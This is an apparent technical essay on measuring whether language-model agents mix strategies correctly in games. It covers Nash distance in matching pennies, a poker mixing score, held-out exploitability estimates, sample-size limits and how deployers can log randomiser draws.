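
### Equilibrium frequencies without mixing

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models play 50 rounds of matching pennies against copies of themselves. They measured how far each match was from equilibrium by its Nash distance:

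d = √(sum of (observed share − equilibrium probability)² over both players' actions)

If a game has several equilibria, d is measured from the nearest one. In matching pennies, d is 0 if both players show each side half the time and 1 if each player only ever shows one side.

At a temperature of 0.7, the three larger models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) had average distances of 0.02, 0.00 and 0.06 because they often alternated between heads and tails. These distances are too small for random play. Two players who flip fair coins for 50 rounds have an average distance of about 0.13, and both get exactly 25 heads only about 1.3% of the time.

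At temperature zero, the two copies of Llama-3-70B alternated in sync, and so did the two copies of Qwen2.5-72B. Player A, who wins when the coins match, won all 50 rounds, and the distance was 0.00. Player B never adapted, although the prompt stated its payoffs correctly. Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, had a much larger distance of 0.76, but its match was more even, and the loser lost 24 points instead of 50.

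Player A's perfect score is also misleading. Its alternation is as predictable as B's, so an opponent who noticed the pattern would have beaten A in every round. A strategy's exploitability depends on how it does against the best possible reply, which a score against one particular opponent may not show.

The problem persisted when different models played each other. In matches between two of the larger models, the average distance was at most 0.04, yet player A finished as much as 64 points ahead of player B, equivalent to winning 41 of 50 rounds.

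The prompt may have helped the models reach the right frequencies, because it stated that the equilibrium was 50/50 and that the game tested randomisation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 12 games with neutral labels whose only equilibrium was mixed, and didn't state that equilibrium in the prompt. No model came near equilibrium in any of them. An evaluation should therefore include unfamiliar games with unequal equilibrium probabilities, which a player can't match just by alternating.

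### Looking for patterns

A simple test for patterns is to count how often a player switches actions. A player that chooses heads with probability p independently each round should switch 2p(1 − p) of the time. This test can detect a player that alternates between heads and tails. It misses one that repeats heads, heads, tails, tails, because that player switches half the time, as expected for independent choices with p = 1/2, even though its next move depends on its last two.

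Foster's data contain a less artificial example. When Nemotron had to choose between two letters with equal probability and could see its past choices, it chose the named letter 65% of the time and switched in 41% of consecutive decisions. That switching rate is close to the roughly 45% expected from independent choices with the same share. But Nemotron chose the named letter eight or nine times in 26 of its 48 ten-move sequences, while independent choices would produce about 12 such sequences. An evaluator therefore has to check the total in each sequence as well as whether each move depends on the one before.

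If an agent keeps a history, tests for independence also need data from runs in which it can see that history. When every decision starts a new conversation, the agent can't react to its earlier moves, so its replies don't show what it would do if it could see them.

However, a pattern can be the better choice, because an agent that reacts to a predictable opponent may earn more than one that mixes. To test whether the agent can protect itself, the evaluator can use an opponent that plays the equilibrium mix, which leaves the agent nothing to exploit.

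### Running the same decision again

Unlike most human players, a software agent can face the same decision hundreds of times without remembering it. Foster used such repetition to measure how often two independent replies to the same prompt agree. If an agent chooses one of two actions with probability p every time, two replies agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

In the game with k = 2, equilibrium requires Row's replies to the same prompt to agree 50% of the time. Without a randomiser, they agreed 94 to 100% of the time, because the models followed the order of the options. With a randomiser, they agreed 49 to 52% of the time.

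Agreement can't show whether the mix is correct, because choosing Left 12.5% of the time and choosing it 87.5% of the time both give 78% agreement. An agent that always plays Top would pass a test of whether wording affects its choices, so passing doesn't show that an agent is mixing. Foster tested Gemma 4 as Column and the three commercial models in both roles, at k = 4 and k = 8. The wording made a detectable difference in only 3 of 42 cases, about as many as chance would produce, even though several of these models were playing almost pure strategies.

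These measures also don't show why an agent's choices vary. When Gemma 4 played Column at k = 8 without a randomiser, it chose Left in 14.7% of replies, and its replies agreed with each other 75% of the time, close to the equilibrium values of 12.5% and 78%. But in the replies that Foster read, Gemma gave a reason for choosing one action, and different lines of reasoning led to different actions. An opponent who sees only the moves can't tell this from a deliberate mix, but changing the temperature or rewriting the prompt could remove the variation.

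### A mixing score for poker

Measuring a mix is harder in poker, where the same situation rarely occurs twice. Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, had seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, play 1,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em at one table. One of their nine measures is a mixing score. It groups a model's actions by betting round and by the model's position at the table, and gives each group the score

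1 − (uses of the most common action / all actions in the group)

The model's overall score is its average score over all groups with at least ten actions. A model that always takes the same action within each group scores 0, and one that uses n actions equally often scores 1 − 1/n. Singla and colleagues report that near-equilibrium strategies typically score between 0.35 and 0.55, and they treat a score below 0.30 as a sign of almost deterministic play.

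The main problem is that the groups ignore the cards the player holds. By the paper's reference values, a near-equilibrium player enters 45% of hands from the dealer's position. Suppose a player always raises with the best 45% of hands there and folds the rest. That player scores 0.45, in the middle of the reference range, without making a random choice. Because the cards are private information, this play looks unpredictable to opponents, but it isn't the randomisation that the score is supposed to detect.

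The score can also be too low. From the first position to act, the reference player plays 19% of hands and folds the rest, so its score before the first shared cards are dealt is 0.19. A score that low counts as almost deterministic, even if the player mixes correctly with every borderline hand.

Small groups lower the score further. With ten observations, a player that chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin scores 0.38 on average, not 0.50, because one action usually comes up more often by chance. A higher score isn't necessarily better. A player that chose uniformly among all legal actions would score very high but play very badly.

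A better measure would compare decisions with the same cards, position and betting history, but the match records are too small for that. They contain 9,115 actions, or about 1,300 per model. Even before any shared cards appear, the 169 kinds of starting hand and seven positions make 1,183 combinations. An evaluator could instead save selected decisions, including any notes the model has written, and rerun each one many times.

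Winnings can't replace this test. After 1,000 hands, the 95% intervals for total winnings still included zero for five of the seven models, and a model can win chips from weak opponents without mixing well.

### Estimating exploitability on held-out moves

Exploitability is the measure closest to what a developer needs to know, but a careless evaluator will find weaknesses that don't exist. Suppose an agent flips a fair coin ten times in matching pennies, and the evaluator chooses the opponent's best single reply after seeing all ten moves. That reply wins about 0.25 pennies per round on average against those same moves, even though the agent is playing perfectly.

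To avoid this, the evaluator should choose the reply using some moves and score it on others, as Foster did by splitting the responses to each prompt in half. The expected gain against a fair coin is then zero. An estimate can be negative, as it was for Claude Haiku 5.5 with a randomiser, because the reply that looked best in the first half may do badly in the second.

With few replies, the method underestimates how much a well-informed opponent could earn. If an agent shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who knows this gains 0.2 pennies per round. An opponent who has seen five replies identifies the right action 68% of the time and gains 0.07 pennies on average. With 20 replies the gain is about 0.13, and with 100 it is about 0.19. Foster had five replies in each half for the commercial models and 20 for the open ones.

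The estimate also depends on what kinds of opponent the evaluator considers. Foster's opponent chooses one action per prompt, which suits a game played once but would fail to detect a player that alternates between actions.

For repeated play, an evaluator can learn a prediction rule from some matches and test it on others. Splitting whole matches is safer than splitting individual rounds, because a round used for learning may give away neighbouring rounds used for testing. A rule that uses more past moves needs more data. With two actions, the last ten moves can form 1,024 different sequences, and the evaluator needs several examples of each. Even with that much data, the test wouldn't detect that an opponent had stolen the seed of a secure pseudorandom generator and could predict the agent's moves. A low estimate of exploitability means only that none of the tested opponents found a weakness.

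### How many moves are enough?

An evaluator needs about 780 independent draws to have an 80% chance of detecting that an agent plays heads with probability 0.55 instead of 0.50, with a 5% risk of wrongly flagging a fair player. Detecting a probability of 0.51 takes about 19,600 draws, because halving the difference from 0.50 roughly quadruples the number needed.

Foster collected 1,440 replies from each open model for each role and prize multiplier, which gave about an 88% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points after correcting for multiple tests. The commercial models gave 360 replies each, so the margin of error was about 5.2 percentage points for proportions near one half. With samples of these sizes, an agent whose results agree with equilibrium could still have a bias worth exploiting.

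Testing for rare actions can take even larger samples. If an agent is supposed to run with probability 1/1,000 in the hide-or-run game, an evaluator needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it run at least once. With fewer draws, the evaluator can't reliably distinguish this agent from one that never runs and never gets home. No feasible number of draws would be enough for probabilities like the 2.9 × 10^−39 on Purgatory's first terrace.

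Games with many actions add another difficulty. *The Broad Optimality of Profile Maximum Likelihood* (2019) defines the basic task, called identity testing. A test must distinguish an agent that plays exactly the target distribution from one whose probabilities differ from it by at least ε in total, with at most a 1/3 chance of error in either case. *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions* (2015) gives the number of draws needed in the worst case as on the order of

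√n / ε²

for n actions. For 100 actions and ε = 0.1, this is 1,000 times some constant. For the 10³³ starting positions in Stratego, it is about 3 × 10¹⁸ times the same constant.

The square root arises because the evaluator has to see repeated actions. Suppose one agent chooses uniformly at random from all n actions, and another does the same from half of them, but the evaluator doesn't know which half. Until an action repeats, the evaluator can't tell the agents apart. The second agent repeats actions more often, but repeats become common for either agent only after about √n draws.

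Testing for patterns takes more data. *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions* gives a sample size on the order of n/ε² pairs of moves for checking whether two moves are independent when each has n possible values. This assumes that the pairs are independent of each other, which consecutive pairs from one long match may not be.

Because of these limits, an evaluator cannot verify the exponentially fine probabilities in Orzech and Rinard's games by watching an agent play. In the eight-action game, the exact strategy plays the last action with probability 9/34, while the closest variant with probabilities in 33rds plays it with probability 8/33. An evaluator would need about 3,000 draws to tell them apart, even if it knew which two strategies to compare. In the 100-action game, detecting a shift of one unit in the numerators from one action to another could take more than 10³³ draws.

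The frequencies in a record of N moves are all fractions with denominator N, so a player with capability N can represent them exactly. An evaluator therefore can't use that record to prove that a player's capability is higher than N. To check exact probabilities, an evaluator has to inspect the stored strategy and the code that draws from it. Differences too small to detect in play usually lower a player's payoff only slightly in a game with a single move, but this isn't true in games without a fixed end.

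### Settings that decide the result in advance

Some evaluation settings determine whether an agent can mix at all. At temperature zero, running the same prompt a thousand times gives practically no more information than running it once. Foster therefore collected only one reply per prompt version at this setting and excluded them from the tests for mixing. These replies can show how wording affects the choice, but not how the agent would mix at a higher temperature.

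A fixed random seed creates the same problem at any temperature. If every run restarts the sampler or the randomiser with the same seed, the runs aren't independent, and counting them as if they were overstates the evidence. An evaluation that estimates probabilities needs a different seed for each run.

Access to a randomiser also changes the results greatly, so an evaluation without one doesn't predict how an agent will play with one, or vice versa. Commercial providers may not disclose all their sampler settings, and Singla and colleagues report that model versions changed during their 27 days of data collection. Results from one version, prompt and set of tools may not apply to the agent that a company later deploys.

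Even a limit on the length of replies can bias the choices that an evaluation counts. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, Qwen3.8 failed to finish 285 of its first 3,024 game replies, nearly all in games with the two larger prizes. Dropping those replies would have left out the longest reasoning in the games that test whether the model can find an unequal mix. Foster instead doubled the limit, and then only 7 of 8,648 replies were cut off.

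### What a deployer can supply

A company that knows the right distribution can state it in the agent's instructions, supply a randomiser and log every draw. It can then check each decision against the logged number. Suppose the agent should play Left with probability 1/8, and its rule is to choose Left whenever the random number is below 0.125. If the number was 0.09 and the agent chose Right, that one decision reveals the error. Without the log, the company would need hundreds of decisions and could only conclude that the frequencies were probably wrong.

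Foster made this check in the task with stated probabilities. The three commercial models followed the rule "choose the named letter only if the draw is below its probability π" in 1,066 to 1,076 of 1,080 decisions. In the rest, they followed the rule "choose it only if the draw is at least 1 − π", which gives the letter the same probability.

But the agent must choose between these rules before it sees the number. When π is 1/2, any action fits one of the two rules, so an agent that chooses the rule afterwards can justify whichever action it prefers. The company can prevent this by fixing the rule in advance or by using ordinary software to turn the number into a move.

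The log must also include draws that the agent didn't use. If an agent with a 1/8 chance of playing Left draws a second time whenever the first draw gives Right, its chance of playing Left rises to 23%. Foster allowed up to four draws per decision and recorded all of them. Only Qwen3.8 and Nemotron drew more than once, in 30 and 17 decisions respectively.

When the agent has to choose the distribution itself, the company can ask it to record its intended probabilities before it receives a random number. The company can then check the choice of probabilities and the resulting move separately. The record and any random number the agent has already received must stay hidden from opponents until the game is over.

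Reproducibility can conflict with unpredictability. Foster generated each random number from a master seed, an identifier for the decision and the number of the draw, so that an auditor could reproduce them. The models never saw the seeds, which had the form of a date followed by two digits, such as 2026101701. This predictable format is harmless in an experiment without a live opponent, but in a real game, an opponent who knew the program and the format would need to try only about 36,500 seeds for any given year.

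A company can avoid most of this conflict by drawing fresh random numbers from the operating system and saving the numbers instead of a seed. An auditor can then check every past move, but nobody can use the log to calculate future ones. If the opponent also wants proof that nobody altered the numbers afterwards, the company can use a long secret seed for one match and publish its cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, before play begins. After the match, the company reveals the seed, and the opponent checks that it matches the hash and reproduces the draws. The company must use a new seed for the next match.
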